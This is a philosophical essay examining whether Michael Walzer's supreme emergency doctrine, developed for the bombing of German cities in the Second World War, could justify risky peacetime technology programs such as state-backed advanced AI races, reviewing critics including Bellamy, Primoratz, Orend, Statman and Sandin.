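# Supreme Emergency Outside War: Can Walzer's Doctrine Justify Dangerous Peacetime Technology Programs?

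## What supreme emergency permits in war

Supreme emergency is a doctrine in the ethics of war that the American political theorist Michael Walzer set out in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He borrowed the phrase from Winston Churchill, who used it in 1939 to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway. The doctrine holds that a political community may override the rights of innocent people in order to survive if it faces a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of German cities in the Second World War, when Britain seemed to have no other way to prevent a Nazi victory. The question for this report is whether the same reasoning could justify a government in running a dangerous research program in peacetime to stop a rival.

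A peacetime technology program is a state-run or state-backed effort to develop a powerful technology while the state is not fighting the rival it fears. The nuclear arsenals of the Cold War came largely out of such programs, and some governments now back work on advanced AI for similar reasons. These programs are easy to defend in terms close to Walzer's, by arguing that the rival is uniquely dangerous, time is short and no safer course is open. But the people who run them seldom intend to kill anyone. They expose others to a risk of harm, including their own citizens, people in other countries and people not yet born. Walzer built his doctrine around deliberate killing in the middle of a war, though he later extended it to nuclear deterrence. Whether it can cover anything else depends on exactly what it permits in war, and on what terms.

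### The rule that the doctrine lifts

The war convention is Walzer's term for the norms, customs, laws and principles that govern how armies may fight. It binds both sides equally, whatever their cause, so a soldier who fights for an aggressor has the same rights in battle as one who resists him. Soldiers may attack enemy soldiers at any time, unless those enemies are wounded or captive. Under the rule of noncombatant immunity, they may never deliberately attack people who are not engaged in fighting.

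Walzer grounds civilians' immunity from attack in individual rights. Everyone starts out with a right not to be attacked, and soldiers lose it because they have allowed themselves to become dangerous to other people. He extends this loss to a limited group of civilians. An army may attack workers in a tank factory while they are at work, though not in their homes. It may not attack workers in a food-processing plant, even if the food goes to the troops, because soldiers would have to eat in peacetime too. Walzer calls everybody else "innocent", by which he means only that they have done nothing to lose their rights. Even people who enthusiastically support the war can be innocent in this sense.

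Wars kill large numbers of innocent people all the same, often without anyone aiming at them. Just war theorists deal with these deaths through the principle of double effect, which Catholic casuists worked out in the Middle Ages. Harm that an agent foresees but does not intend can be permissible where the same harm, if intended, would not be. In Walzer's statement of the principle, an act likely to kill noncombatants is permissible on four conditions:

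1. The act is a legitimate act of war.
2. Its direct effect is morally acceptable, such as the destruction of military supplies.
3. The agent aims only at that effect, and the civilian deaths are neither one of his ends nor a means to them.
4. The good effect is good enough to compensate for the bad one.

Walzer thinks this lets soldiers off too lightly. Bellamy explains in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* that the distinction between intending a death and foreseeing it may, by itself, give civilians no protection in practice. Walzer therefore adds to the third condition that the agent must try to reduce the harm he foresees and accept risk or harm to himself in doing so. His example is Frank Richards, a British private in the First World War whose unit had to clear cellars in a French village. The safe method was to throw a bomb in first and look afterwards.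 Richards and a companion shouted down one cellar twice, heard nothing, and were about to pull the pins when a young woman came up the steps from the cellar, where her family was. The unrevised principle would have allowed Richards to throw the bomb without shouting first.

A larger case concerns the heavy-water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway, which the Allies wanted to destroy in order to delay a German atomic bomb. British and Norwegian officials chose a commando raid over an air attack because it was less likely to injure civilians. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, but the second succeeded without casualties. When the Germans resumed production under much tighter security, American planes bombed the plant and killed twenty-two Norwegian civilians. Walzer thinks that by then double effect did justify the air attack.

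Walzer holds that civilians have a right to "due care", but he gives no figure for how much risk soldiers must take on to provide it. The standard varies with the target, the urgency and the available technology. He compares this to a gas company working on the lines under a street in peacetime. The company owes the residents very strict safety standards, but it may relax them without violating anyone's rights if the work is urgent because an explosion threatens the next street.

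Walzer needs supreme emergency only for the intentional killing of innocent people, which double effect does not permit. Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, thinks Walzer draws this boundary in the wrong place. On his view, someone who has moral reasons to go ahead, knowing that innocent people will die as a result, already faces a supreme emergency, whether or not he intends the deaths. The concept, and the guilt that comes with it, would then apply to much of ordinary warfare.

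### When the rule gives way

Walzer describes four positions a commander could take if he could win only by attacking civilians. He could drop the rules of war whenever victory matters enough, or let them weaken in proportion to the justice of his cause, which Walzer calls the sliding scale. He could also keep the rules whatever happens, or keep them until catastrophe is imminent and then break them. Walzer takes the last position, which he sums up in the maxim "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall."

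Philosophers call this type of position threshold deontology, the view that moral prohibitions hold regardless of consequences until the consequences become catastrophic. A consequentialist has no such threshold, because he weighs outcomes however few deaths are involved. If a raid destroying a town would kill 10,000 civilians but shorten the war enough to save 20,000, he will think it right, other things being equal. Walzer would forbid it, because he does not weigh lives in this way unless the survival of a community is in question.

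Walzer's threshold looks arbitrary. If consequences can justify killing the innocent just above it, it is hard to see why they count for nothing just below it. Bellamy adds that Walzer is inconsistent, because he bases noncombatant immunity on fundamental rights and rejects utilitarianism, but then relies on utilitarian reasoning when those rights matter most. In Walzer's defense, Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, argues that the exemption is "tightly cabined" and fits both his pluralism about the foundations of ethics and the value he places on political community. Primoratz (2010), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, replies that a moral theorist can take account of consequences without being a consequentialist, since a consequentialist holds that *only* consequences count. That seems right, and it answers the charge of inconsistency but not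 the charge of arbitrariness, so much still depends on where Walzer sets the threshold.

In chapter 16 of *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer defines a supreme emergency by two criteria. The danger must be imminent, and it must be "unusual and horrifying". Both criteria must be met, so a danger that is "close but not serious" or "serious but not close" does not qualify.

Walzer objects here to politicians who treat the closeness of a danger as enough to justify any means of defense. Stanley Baldwin had argued in 1932 that no treaty against bombing would hold in war, because a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has. Walzer answers that people can do better than that, and that we often tell individuals they have a duty to accept risk, even death, rather than attack the innocent. Nations also say their backs are to the wall when they face very different dangers, from losing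 a strip of territory or paying an indemnity to the exile or murder of millions of their people. Only dangers near the worse end of that range can count as a supreme emergency, and Walzer marks that end with Nazism, "an ultimate threat to everything decent in our lives". The danger need not threaten a whole continent, as Nazism did. He is inclined to think that the enslavement or extermination of a single nation would suffice, "though not without hesitation and worry".

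Imminence is the more complicated criterion. Bellamy finds two requirements in it. The danger must be present and real, not just a feared future one, and leaders must have no alternative to violating the rights of noncombatants. A situation can meet one requirement without meeting the other. An enemy may be at the border while other means of defense remain, or a community may run out of alternatives long before the enemy arrives.

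In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Waldron reads Walzer as thinking aloud about a terrible kind of case, not proposing that states amend the laws of war to provide for it. Waldron also raises the possibility that the idea of supreme emergency applies neutrally, in which case a country's enemies could invoke it too.

### The bombing of German cities

A June 1940 directive required British bomber crews to identify and aim at their targets and forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command was told simply to aim at the center of a city. By early 1942 the orders named built-up areas as the aiming points and expressly excluded dockyards and aircraft factories. That year Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, justified the bombing by arguing that concentrating on working-class districts could make a third of the German population homeless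 by 1943.

The limits of the aircraft had a lot to do with this. British bombers could operate effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the attacking force reached and attacked the target, and that only a third of those planes, or roughly two in nine of the whole force, dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. Once commanders knew this, they could no longer appeal to double effect. Even if they had kept naming factories as their targets, a factory would probably have survived while the streets around it were destroyed, and calling that destruction a side effect would have been dishonest.

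As Walzer frames it, Britain could either bomb cities or mount no offensive against Germany. France had fallen and Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. "The bombers alone", Churchill said in September 1940, "provide the means of victory." Walzer treats the decision as a wager, in which leaders stake a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". They cannot know that the crime will avert the evil, or that nothing else would. He asks them to study the case as closely as they can, take the best advice, look for alternatives, and make sure that their fear is neither hysterical nor self-serving. If they have done all that, in his view, they must take the wager. He puts no numbers on the odds, saying only that the more certain a German victory looked without the bombing, the more justifiable the bombing was.

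Walzer condemns most of the British bombing campaign that he uses to illustrate the doctrine, because he places the emergency between the summer of 1940 and the summer of 1942. In July 1942 Churchill remarked that Russian successes against the German army and the arrival of American men and munitions had "rendered other possibilities open", but he still wanted the raids to continue, and they did until the spring of 1945. By Walzer's figures, the British policy killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. The great majority of the civilians died after the emergency had passed.

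Defenders of the later raids said that they would end the war sooner and with fewer deaths overall. Walzer says this would not justify the raids even if it were true, because how quickly a war is won, and with how many deaths, is a different matter from whether a community survives. He says the same about Hiroshima. American officials argued that the atomic bomb spared both sides an invasion and further months of fire-bombing. But the United States was itself threatening to invade and to burn more cities, in pursuit of an unconditional surrender that Walzer thinks it should never have demanded. Britain in 1940 could argue that it had to bomb to stop the Germans from doing something unbearable, whereas the danger that American officials cited in 1945 was what their own side would otherwise do. A government that could remove the danger by changing its own aims is not in a supreme emergency.

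Walzer acknowledges that his account of 1940 is partly idealized. He calls it a "morally important fantasy", in which he imagines himself in power and supposes that without the raids the chance of eventually defeating Germany would fall drastically. Bellamy identifies two convenient fictions in it: that Britain stood alone and that bombing cities was its only option. Britain had considerable help from Australia, Canada and India, and there were repeated calls at the time to use the bombers to support ground forces. Bellamy concludes that better alternatives always exist and that the exception therefore never applies, although he would let leaders in an extreme crisis take greater risks with enemy civilians, provided they aim only at military targets. Primoratz accepts an exception similar to Walzer's, with a far stricter threshold, but still calls the actual campaign an "utterly indefensible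 and unmitigated atrocity".

These historical objections do not refute the doctrine, because it is conditional. It permits breaking the rule if the danger is of this kind and nothing else will avert it. But the objections leave the doctrine without a clear historical example, which is a reason to be suspicious of any government that claims to be facing a supreme emergency.

### Rights that remain in force

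For Walzer, overriding a right means acting against it while it remains in full force, so the act still wrongs the person who holds it. This distinguishes his view from the sliding scale. Many people took comfort in the thought that the cities were German and some of the victims were Nazis, as if that weakened the rights of the other victims. Walzer asks them to imagine that the same strategy had required the deliberate slaughter of French civilians. Everyone would find that harder to approve, yet French and German noncombatants have the same immunity. Leaders who bomb a city in a supreme emergency have to admit that they are killing innocent people.

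The act is then both right and wrong, which looks like a contradiction. Primoratz traces the idea to Walzer's earlier work on "dirty hands", the predicament of a politician who can prevent something extremely bad only by breaking a stringent moral rule. He ought to break it, because his office exists to protect the community, but he still does wrong by breaking it. The philosopher Brian Orend tries to resolve the paradox by arguing that the killing is wrong and nothing justifies it, but extreme duress may excuse it, much as we might excuse a man under murderous attack who grabs a bystander as a shield. Primoratz replies that this misdescribes how governments behave. The decision to bomb cities is made by political and military committees, who work in conditions that allow rational thought and would send any member who began to act like a terrified animal out of the room. The reply is convincing,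 and it is even stronger against anyone who would plead duress on behalf of a research program with a budget and a ten-year plan.

Walzer is less sure what should follow from the remaining guilt. He rules out legal punishment and concedes that it is "radically unclear" what should take its place. His closest example is the treatment of Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command from February 1942 to the end of the war and fought every attempt to use his planes for anything but city bombing. Unlike other well-known commanders, Harris received no peerage after the war, and he left England for Rhodesia in resentment. A plaque in Westminster Abbey lists the pilots of Fighter Command who died, but when Walzer wrote, the bomber crews had no plaque there, though they had suffered far heavier casualties.

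The example is awkward, as Walzer admits. Most of what Harris did came after the emergency was over, when the right course was to stop, so his was not a true case of dirty hands. He had also done what his government wanted, and Churchill deserved a full share of any blame. Walzer still sees the snub as a small step back toward the rules that the bombing had broken. Churchill never admitted that the bombing was a wrong. Walzer would have preferred him to tell the country about the wrongs done to secure its survival, and to praise the crews' courage while insisting that nobody could take pride in what they had done.

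### The definition in "Emergency Ethics"

Walzer returned to the subject in *Emergency ethics*, a lecture at the US Air Force Academy on November 21, 1988. In the lecture, he defines a supreme emergency as a situation in which "our deepest values and our collective survival" face imminent danger (Walzer, 1988). The danger must still be imminent, but the definition now specifies that it must threaten both values and survival, replacing the loose phrase about an unusual and horrifying danger. Walzer treats the two as connected because a community's values are embodied in its shared way of life, so whatever threatens to destroy the community threatens them too. This makes the definition narrower than it may sound. Neither a very large number of deaths nor the loss of a nation's power or standing is enough by itself.

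In the book, Walzer had said that the only restraints on military action that remain in an emergency are usefulness and proportionality. In the lecture, he allows leaders to do whatever is militarily necessary, as long as it does not bring about a worse disaster than the one they are trying to prevent. His only example of a worse disaster is the destruction of humanity.

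## Why the permission exists and whether it reaches beyond war

How far Walzer's doctrine extends depends on why it holds. If leaders may kill the innocent because their community's survival is at stake, a plague could justify as much as an invasion. But if the permission depends on the victims belonging to a group that is attacking the community, it covers nobody outside that group. Philosophers have proposed at least five explanations, some of which would justify the killing, while others only excuse it or make sense of it. The explanations also differ on whether the danger has to come from a war, or even from an enemy.

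### The survival of a community

Walzer's own argument has three premises:

1. The survival and freedom of political communities, whose members inherit a way of life and pass it on to their children, are the highest values of international society.
2. Leaders have a duty to protect their community. They may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law, but they may not sacrifice their fellow citizens.
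3. In a supreme emergency, they can save the community only by overriding the rights of innocent people.

He concludes that they may override those rights, and indeed that they must.

Few people would accept the same argument from an individual. Walzer agrees that a man under murderous attack may fight his attacker but may not kill a bystander to save himself. Yet he allows a community to do what its members may not, and he is not sure that he "can account for the difference" without ascribing to communal life a transcendence that he does not believe it has. He wonders whether the difference is that a nation has more lives to lose than a person, but then large nations would have a wider license than small ones, and he doubts that they do. His final answer, closer to a conviction than an argument, is that we can go on living with the fact that some individuals get murdered, but the enslavement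 or massacre of whole peoples would make the world "literally unbearable".

In the lecture "Emergency ethics", Walzer borrows Edmund Burke's picture of political society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. He says that a supreme emergency threatens the community's "ongoingness". Its members face the end of a way of life as well as their own deaths.

Critics often complain that this ranks communities above persons. Reiner (2015), in *'Supreme Emergencies', Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, replies that Walzer values a community only for its value to its members. Each community forms a moral world and shapes its members' identities, so belonging to a self-governing community is among their most important interests. This answers the complaint, but it does not remove Walzer's own difficulty. My interest in my community explains why its destruction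 would be a disaster for me, but not why anyone may kill strangers to prevent it, when nobody may kill a stranger to prevent my death.

None of the three premises refers to war, and a flood or an epidemic can end a community just as an army can. The premises also do not restrict who the innocent victims may be, which fits Walzer's insistence that French civilians had the same immunity as German ones.

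### The lesser evil

A simpler argument does not rely on the special value of communities. The deaths of innocent Germans were terrible, but a Nazi victory would have been far worse. If people can prevent a much greater evil only by committing a lesser one, they may commit it. This reasoning does not require a war or an enemy, only a large enough difference between the two outcomes.

Daniel Statman objected in 2006 that justifying the permission by counting lives does not match what believers in supreme emergency think. Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, illustrates the objection with an example. A large, evil state is about to exterminate a small, decent one and threatens nobody else. The small state can save itself only by using weapons of mass destruction, which would kill more innocent people than they would save. If only the number of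 lives matters, the small state should accept its own destruction. Yet the exemption, as people usually understand it, allows the small state to use the weapons. Threshold deontology has the same problem, because it also measures the size of the catastrophe by adding up harms. People who accept the permission seem to be favoring their own community regardless of how many lives are lost.

Benbaji tries to rescue the lesser-evil argument by changing what counts as evil. Under his "rights consequentialism", an outcome is worse the more rights people violate in it, the weightier those rights are, and the more disrespectful the violations. The worst violations are dehumanizing killings, in which the killer believes that his victims have no moral worth and that killing them promotes the good. Someone who murders his mother for an inheritance need not believe this, but the Nazi plan for world domination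 depended on it. Benbaji suggests that the destruction of the small state might therefore be worse than the killing of two million innocent people in the large one, since the defenders would not be denying anyone's humanity.

Benbaji uses the same idea to explain why natural disasters seem different. Suppose an asteroid is about to hit New York and the United States can save hundreds of thousands of people only by diverting it to Libya. He holds that the exemption does not allow this, because death by asteroid is not dehumanizing. But elsewhere he says a secret service could subject an innocent scientist to a dehumanizing interrogation if nothing else would prevent an accidental nuclear catastrophe. In that case, mass death with no dehumanizing aim behind it does justify a grave violation of someone's rights. So his theory does not exclude threats without an enemy. It requires more to be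 at stake before such a violation is justified, and a large enough accident could meet that requirement.

Benbaji also acknowledges that the lesser-evil argument is hard to confine to emergencies. If a massive killing is permissible to prevent massive dehumanization, a small killing ought to be permissible to prevent a small amount of it, and civilians would then lose some of their immunity in ordinary wars. The same problem would arise in peacetime, because a government that defends a dangerous program as the lesser evil is weighing harms against benefits, and it could do that whether or not it faced an emergency.

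### Defense against a threatening collective

Special permissions are moral permissions to do what is ordinarily prohibited, and they arise only in extreme circumstances. Statman suggests that if anything can justify them, it is self-defense. In this argument, the threatened community is a victim and the threatening collective is an attacker. A victim may kill an attacker if he has to, and if ten culpable attackers threaten his life, he may kill all ten. A community may likewise kill as many members of the threatening collective as its survival requires.

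Benbaji points out that this explains both intuitions that were a problem for the lesser-evil view. The small state may use its weapons because numbers matter little in self-defense. The United States may not send the asteroid to Libya, because a victim may not use a bystander as a shield.

Statman nevertheless thinks the argument fails. On the theory of self-defense that he accepts, people become liable to defensive killing by being responsible for an unjust threat. Killing them then shifts the harm from an innocent victim to someone who ought to bear it. A German street cleaner was not responsible for the threat from Nazi Germany, and a German child was even less so. Holding them responsible for what other Germans did would, he says, be "ridiculous". Even if we may sometimes kill an innocent attacker, such as someone who has no control over what he is doing, the street cleaner is not attacking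 anybody, and Statman regards him as a bystander. He concludes that the exemption has no moral basis, although Benbaji allows for a milder reading, on which Statman finds the exemption intuitively plausible but cannot find a theory to support it.

This argument depends on conflict more than any of the others. Fighting need not have begun, but there has to be an attacker, and the argument permits harm only to people on the attacker's side. The argument is therefore almost useless for defending a research program. A government that endangers its own citizens cannot say that they are part of the threat, and it cannot say so of people in any other country except the rival that the program is meant to counter.

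### Tragedy and duress

Orend (2005), in *Is There a Supreme Emergency Exemption?*, argues that no such exemption exists. Deliberately killing civilians and failing to protect one's own civilians from massacre are both severe wrongs. In a supreme emergency every viable option involves one of them, so none is permissible. Orend calls this a moral tragedy, and he therefore offers leaders the excuse of duress but no justification. He would extend the excuse to everyone involved, with no trials and no public shaming of one man like Harris, but the country would owe its citizens and the world a full account of what it did.

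Since morality cannot choose between the options, Orend offers five rules of prudence, which are supposed to help a desperate country survive:

1. Keep extreme measures as a last resort, after trying such things as conscription, assassination or a retreat from the border.
2. Declare publicly what you intend to do, which may give the aggressor pause.
3. Appeal to other countries for help, without relying on getting it.
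4. Act in order to survive, and not out of revenge or bloodlust.
5. Take only measures that have a reasonable probability of success.

He calls the fifth "absolutely vital". If the aggressor's army is the danger, he asks, how is killing the aggressor's civilians going to help?

Orend's claim of tragedy is open to doubt. Primoratz separates moral conflicts, in which one requirement outweighs the other, from true dilemmas, in which the two are equally weighty. In a conflict, the agent ought to follow the weightier requirement and regret violating the other. Orend would have to show that the two wrongs always balance, and there is no obvious reason why they should. In *Moral Tragedies, Supreme Emergencies and National Defence*, Statman (2006) examines the same move for a group that can defend itself only by force but does not meet the usual conditions for self-defense. He argues that treating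 this case as a tragic dilemma is attractive but ultimately fails. Orend could instead rely on duress alone, since duress can excuse a plainly wrong choice. His argument would then depend entirely on comparing a government to a terrified man, a comparison Primoratz has good reason to reject.

Orend appeals to self-preservation, so his reasoning does not depend on a war between states. His most likely real cases include the Armenians in Turkey during the First World War, the Jews of Europe in the early 1940s and the Tutsis of Rwanda, who all faced genocide. He is much less willing to find an emergency when a powerful state feels threatened. He argues that the September 11 attacks did not put the United States in a supreme emergency, because it was nowhere near military defeat.

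### When restraint stops working

Waldron suggests that Walzer is thinking aloud about what happens, and what ought to happen, when ordinary restraints on fighting are no longer viable. On this reading, the restraints are viable only in certain circumstances, and the stakes in a war can rise so high that those circumstances no longer hold. Waldron also asks whether the stakes must be the extinction of a society or of a whole civilization.

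A skeptic might answer that moral restraint never fails so completely. Primoratz finds the idea of a threat to "morality itself" unintelligible, and points out that inmates and even guards in Nazi and Soviet camps went on thinking and acting morally. But Waldron's suggestion concerns only the rules of war, a particular practice that can break down while the people in it go on making moral judgments. The more serious limitation is that a breakdown explains why leaders might stop following a rule, but does not by itself permit anything or settle what they should do instead.

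The philosopher Tom Sorell applies a related idea to emergencies of every kind, including natural disasters. He fears that they can suck people into a "moral black hole" where everyday morality no longer holds, and he thinks governments may take extraordinary measures to prevent this. Tanguay-Renaud (2009), in *Making Sense of 'Public' Emergencies*, criticizes Sorell for failing to separate two reasons why an emergency might be a government's business. The first is scale, since governments usually have the money, expertise and manpower to deal with large disasters, though a poor or weak state may have none of these. The second is that some emergencies interfere with the government's ability to perform its own role. Tanguay-Renaud thinks these are the emergencies that deserve to be called public, and that they differ too much for any single set of exceptional powers to suit them all.

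Tanguay-Renaud gives the example of Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988. In a war emergency, the act lets the federal government make any orders it reasonably believes are necessary or advisable. In a "public welfare emergency", such as a pandemic or an industrial accident, it allows only a limited list of measures, which must be closely tailored to the emergency. The law therefore recognizes emergencies outside war but gives governments much less discretion in them. Tanguay-Renaud warns that legal definitions do not settle the moral question. Even so, the distinction makes sense on Waldron's reading, because in peacetime courts and legislatures are still sitting and regulators can still inspect a laboratory. A race with a rival may end the hope of a binding agreement between the two sides but leave every other restraint working. A government would have to show that each restraint it wanted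 to set aside had failed.

Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, doubts that supreme emergency needs a special account. He argues that the rules for justifying widespread violations of rights are already well understood, and that supreme emergency is just one important case of applying them. If he is right, the reasoning carries over easily to peacetime, but a government that calls its situation a supreme emergency must still meet the same standard as anyone else who wants to override people's rights.

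### Rejecting or narrowing the doctrine

Extending the doctrine to peacetime makes little sense if it is mistaken even in war. Bellamy makes four objections to it. The first is that it is inconsistent, but his deeper worry here is that civilians lose their protection because of what other people have done, which makes a supposedly fundamental right conditional. Making the right conditional also makes the exception easy to claim. Serbs in the 1990s could have argued that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would lead to the massacre and expulsion of their people. Bellamy does not find this argument very plausible, but he thinks Walzer's doctrine allows them to make it.

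Bellamy's second objection is that exceptions weaken the rule protecting noncombatants. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require humane treatment "in all circumstances" for people taking no active part in hostilities. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, leaders who order direct attacks on noncombatants face criminal charges. None of the legal and moral sources he cites makes this protection depend on military necessity.

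The third objection is that Britain had so few options in 1940 because of two decades of planning. As early as 1918, the chief of the British air staff, Frederick Sykes, wanted to bomb industrial centers to destroy the workers' morale. Hugh Trenchard, the first head of the Royal Air Force, promoted the same strategy between the wars. Wing Commander John Slessor proposed an alternative in lectures to army officers between 1931 and 1934, arguing that bombers should attack an enemy's supply lines and communications and support troops on the ground. Bellamy argues that if Slessor's view had prevailed, the government would have had more options in 1940 than bombing cities or doing nothing.

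Finally, Bellamy argues that killing civilians is bad strategy. Bombing cities uses bombs that could have hit the enemy's army, and German production more than tripled between February 1942 and July 1944 despite the bombing. He finds it difficult to recall a case in which killing noncombatants won a war.

The strategic objection applies less well to peacetime programs, because it concerns a method that did not work, whereas a new weapon might stop a rival. The historical objection is more troubling for anyone who wants to extend the doctrine, because a government that starts a peacetime program is choosing which options it will have later. If officials spend twenty years preparing one terrible response and neglect the alternatives, they can truthfully say that they have no other choice, but they will have caused this themselves.

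Lund defends Walzer against the charge of inconsistency partly by citing Walzer's doubts about whether abstract philosophy can answer pressing political questions. On this view, nobody should expect the doctrine to work like a formula, and Walzer never claims that it does. But this is less reassuring when a government applies the doctrine to itself. Stephen Nathanson, one of the critics Primoratz discusses, observes that many Americans would have called the situation after September 11 a supreme emergency, and that supporters of Osama bin Laden probably saw the United States as an ultimate threat to everything decent in their own lives. Another critic, C.A.J. Coady, sees no reason to exempt states from the ban on killing civilians but not insurgents, or even a huge corporation on which many people's livelihoods depend. Both critics conclude that the ban should be absolute.

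Primoratz agrees with much of the criticism but keeps an exception. He finds four thresholds in Walzer's writings. In descending order, they are a threat to morality itself, the extermination or enslavement of many peoples, the extermination or enslavement of one people, and a threat to the "survival and freedom" of a political community. He rejects the first as unintelligible and the last as ambiguous, because it could mean no more than a state's loss of independence. He also excludes enslavement, since enslaved people can still hope for freedom. That leaves the extermination of a people, and he adds ethnic cleansing because a people driven from its land loses the place where its way of life can continue. He calls these two wrongs "moral disaster". The exception is available to any people, with or without a state, which answers part of Coady's objection.

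Primoratz also demands better evidence than Walzer does. He thinks that Walzer, in accepting his wager, takes the enormity of the threat seriously but forgets the enormity of the remedy. Primoratz would allow the killing only if leaders have very strong reasons to believe that it will work and that nothing else will. He replies to those who fear a slippery slope that their argument gets weaker as the harm from obeying the rule grows. A people facing extermination could hardly accept that it must die so that others will not abuse the exception.

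This doctrine is more defensible than Walzer's and much harder for a peacetime program to satisfy. Falling behind a rival, or even coming under its political domination, would not be a moral disaster in Primoratz's sense. A government would need strong reasons to believe that the rival's success would end in the extermination or expulsion of a people, and that its own program would prevent this.

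### Threats without an enemy

A 2009 paper by the philosopher Per Sandin tests most directly whether the doctrine applies outside war. Sandin starts from three features that Statman had found in the standard cases of supreme emergency. The danger threatens a particular community, not just a large number of unrelated people. The threat is antagonistic, meaning that an agent intends it, unlike an epidemic or an earthquake. The people harmed by the emergency measures belong to the group that poses the threat. Sandin asks whether the doctrine still applies when there is no antagonist.

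Sandin's main example is the Flu Bug Hatchery. In a poor part of the world, small farmers called the Farm People live very close to their pigs and ducks, and an unusually contagious and deadly new flu virus is emerging among them. They do not know this, and there is no time to educate them. If nobody acts, a pandemic will nearly wipe out our community. The only way to stop it is to treat the Farm People in ways that morality normally prohibits, such as isolating them or forcing them to take antivirals or vaccines with gruesome and sometimes lethal side effects. Sandin admits there is little evidence on how well quarantine works against pandemic flu, but he thinks containing an outbreak at its source is at least theoretically possible.

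Sandin finds that a version of Walzer's doctrine applies outside war, because if our deepest values depend on the survival of our community, a virus can threaten them as much as an army can. He is much less sure that the doctrine is right. Walzer says that in a supreme emergency we "can't help" judging by consequences, but this is a claim about psychology, and it is not obvious that everyone reacts this way. Walzer's one limit, that the measures must not bring about a worse disaster, is also hard to apply, because people acting in haste and confusion will struggle to tell whether they are about to cross it. Sandin notes that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had to consider whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

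He also doubts that the end of a community is always "moral extinction", since communities come and go and ways of life change without it. He imagines that we can save our small community only by doing something that kills people in many communities, including our own, say everyone above a certain age. The deaths are so spread out that no other community comes close to extinction, but in total they far exceed the number we would lose if we did nothing. Walzer's doctrine seems to allow this, because only one way of life is in danger and the measure saves it. Sandin reasonably finds that counterintuitive. The example also resembles a dangerous technology program more closely than the bombing of Germany does, because such a program can spread its risks thinly over many countries for the sake of one.

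Orend's account applies to the flu case even more readily, because it depends on the will to survive and not on who caused the danger. Sandin notes that it would apply equally to a country on the brink of war. But he thinks the account fails in every setting. Animal instincts belong to individuals, and an individual whose country is in peril may want to flee it. The prudential rules are also poor guides to survival. If we announce our plans, the Farm People may hide or run away and spread the virus faster. When death is otherwise nearly certain, even a treatment with a tiny chance of working is worth trying. Orend's demand for a reasonable probability of success makes better sense as a moral rule, because it would be wrong to expose the Farm People to great risks to reduce our own very slightly. Sandin concludes that morality has come in "through the back door" and that only the rule about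 acting in order to survive is plainly prudential.

Stephen John, who also wrote in 2009 about emergencies in both war and public health, gives uncertainty a different role. He compares deontologists with act consequentialists, who judge each act by its results, and rule consequentialists, who follow the rules that would have the best results over time. Leaders usually have to act in "epistemically murky" situations, where nobody can be sure what a moral principle requires. John therefore suggests that deontologists adopt the conventions that, over many cases, will come closest to what their principles demand. In a supreme emergency, however, leaders can see what the principle requires, and it conflicts with the convention.

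This goes against the usual picture of emergencies as times of confusion. If John is right, the uncertainty that made Walzer's leaders wager in 1940 was a reason to keep to the convention, which puts him close to Primoratz. Their view also suits peacetime better than Walzer's. A government in a technology race must guess how far its rival has got, what the rival would do with success, and whether its own program would prevent that or provoke it. While it is guessing, the ordinary rules about whom it may endanger are its best guide.

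### A rival without an attack

A technology race falls between the bombing of Germany and the Flu Bug Hatchery. It involves a rival who has intentions and can change them, but who has not attacked. The threat might become antagonistic if the rival finished the technology and used it to conquer or destroy. It might also be a danger that people cause without intending to, which Sandin mentions only in passing. His example is climate change, and a catastrophic accident in the rival's laboratory would be another. A government could have good reason to fear both an attack and an accident. But if it mainly fears an accident, it has to explain why a second program, which could have accidents too, would make anyone safer.

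A race may well have the first of Statman's three features, since a whole community could be in danger, but it has the second only in part. It usually lacks the third, because the people whom a program endangers are mostly not the rival's. Self-defense then cannot justify endangering them, and the arguments most likely to apply are the survival of the community and the lesser evil. Neither requires a war, but both require that there be no other way to avert the danger. Britain in 1940 could not have removed the Nazi threat by grounding its own bombers. In a race, however, each side's program is part of what the other side fears, and each can cite the other's work as proof of its own emergency. If a government could reduce the danger by slowing down or offering terms, it still has an alternative, and Walzer's permission does not yet apply.

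## Deliberate killing compared with imposed risk

Suppose a government in a technology race really has run out of alternatives. It still has to say which moral rule it wants permission to break. In war, Walzer's doctrine lifts the ban on deliberately attacking the innocent. But apart from deliberate experiments on people, a research program does its harm through accidents, leaks and misuse, which its managers would rather avoid. What they do is impose a risk: they expose people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to extend the doctrine:

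1. Supreme emergency is a special permission, so it makes a difference only if a strict prohibition would otherwise forbid the act.
2. In war, that prohibition is noncombatant immunity, which covers intentional attacks.
3. A research program usually endangers people as a side effect, so noncombatant immunity does not forbid it.
4. Either some other strict prohibition covers imposed risk, or none does.
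5. If none does, ordinary proportionality applies. The good that the government expects must outweigh the harm that it risks, and a program that passes this test needs no special permission.
6. If one does, whoever extends the doctrine must say what the prohibition is and when it gives way.

So the extension is either unnecessary or incomplete. A defender of the program could deny step 5 and argue that even unintended harm needs special permission, or accept step 6 and supply the missing rule.

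### Proportionality in an emergency

Bellamy rejects Walzer's exception, but he agrees that leaders facing a supreme emergency should not have to fight as cautiously as they would in an ordinary war. He distinguishes discrimination, which absolutely forbids intentional attacks on noncombatants, from proportionality, which limits the deaths that an army foresees but does not intend. The proportionality limit rises with the stakes. In an emergency, pilots may fly higher to avoid anti-aircraft fire, although more of their bombs will miss, and commanders may send extra planes to compensate. Soldiers need not check an area for civilians before firing. Bellamy would accept "almost any degree of collateral damage" if the target is legitimate and important enough and the deaths are not the means of victory. He thinks this might even permit the use of small nuclear weapons against concentrations of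 troops, but it would never permit the fire-bombing of a city center.

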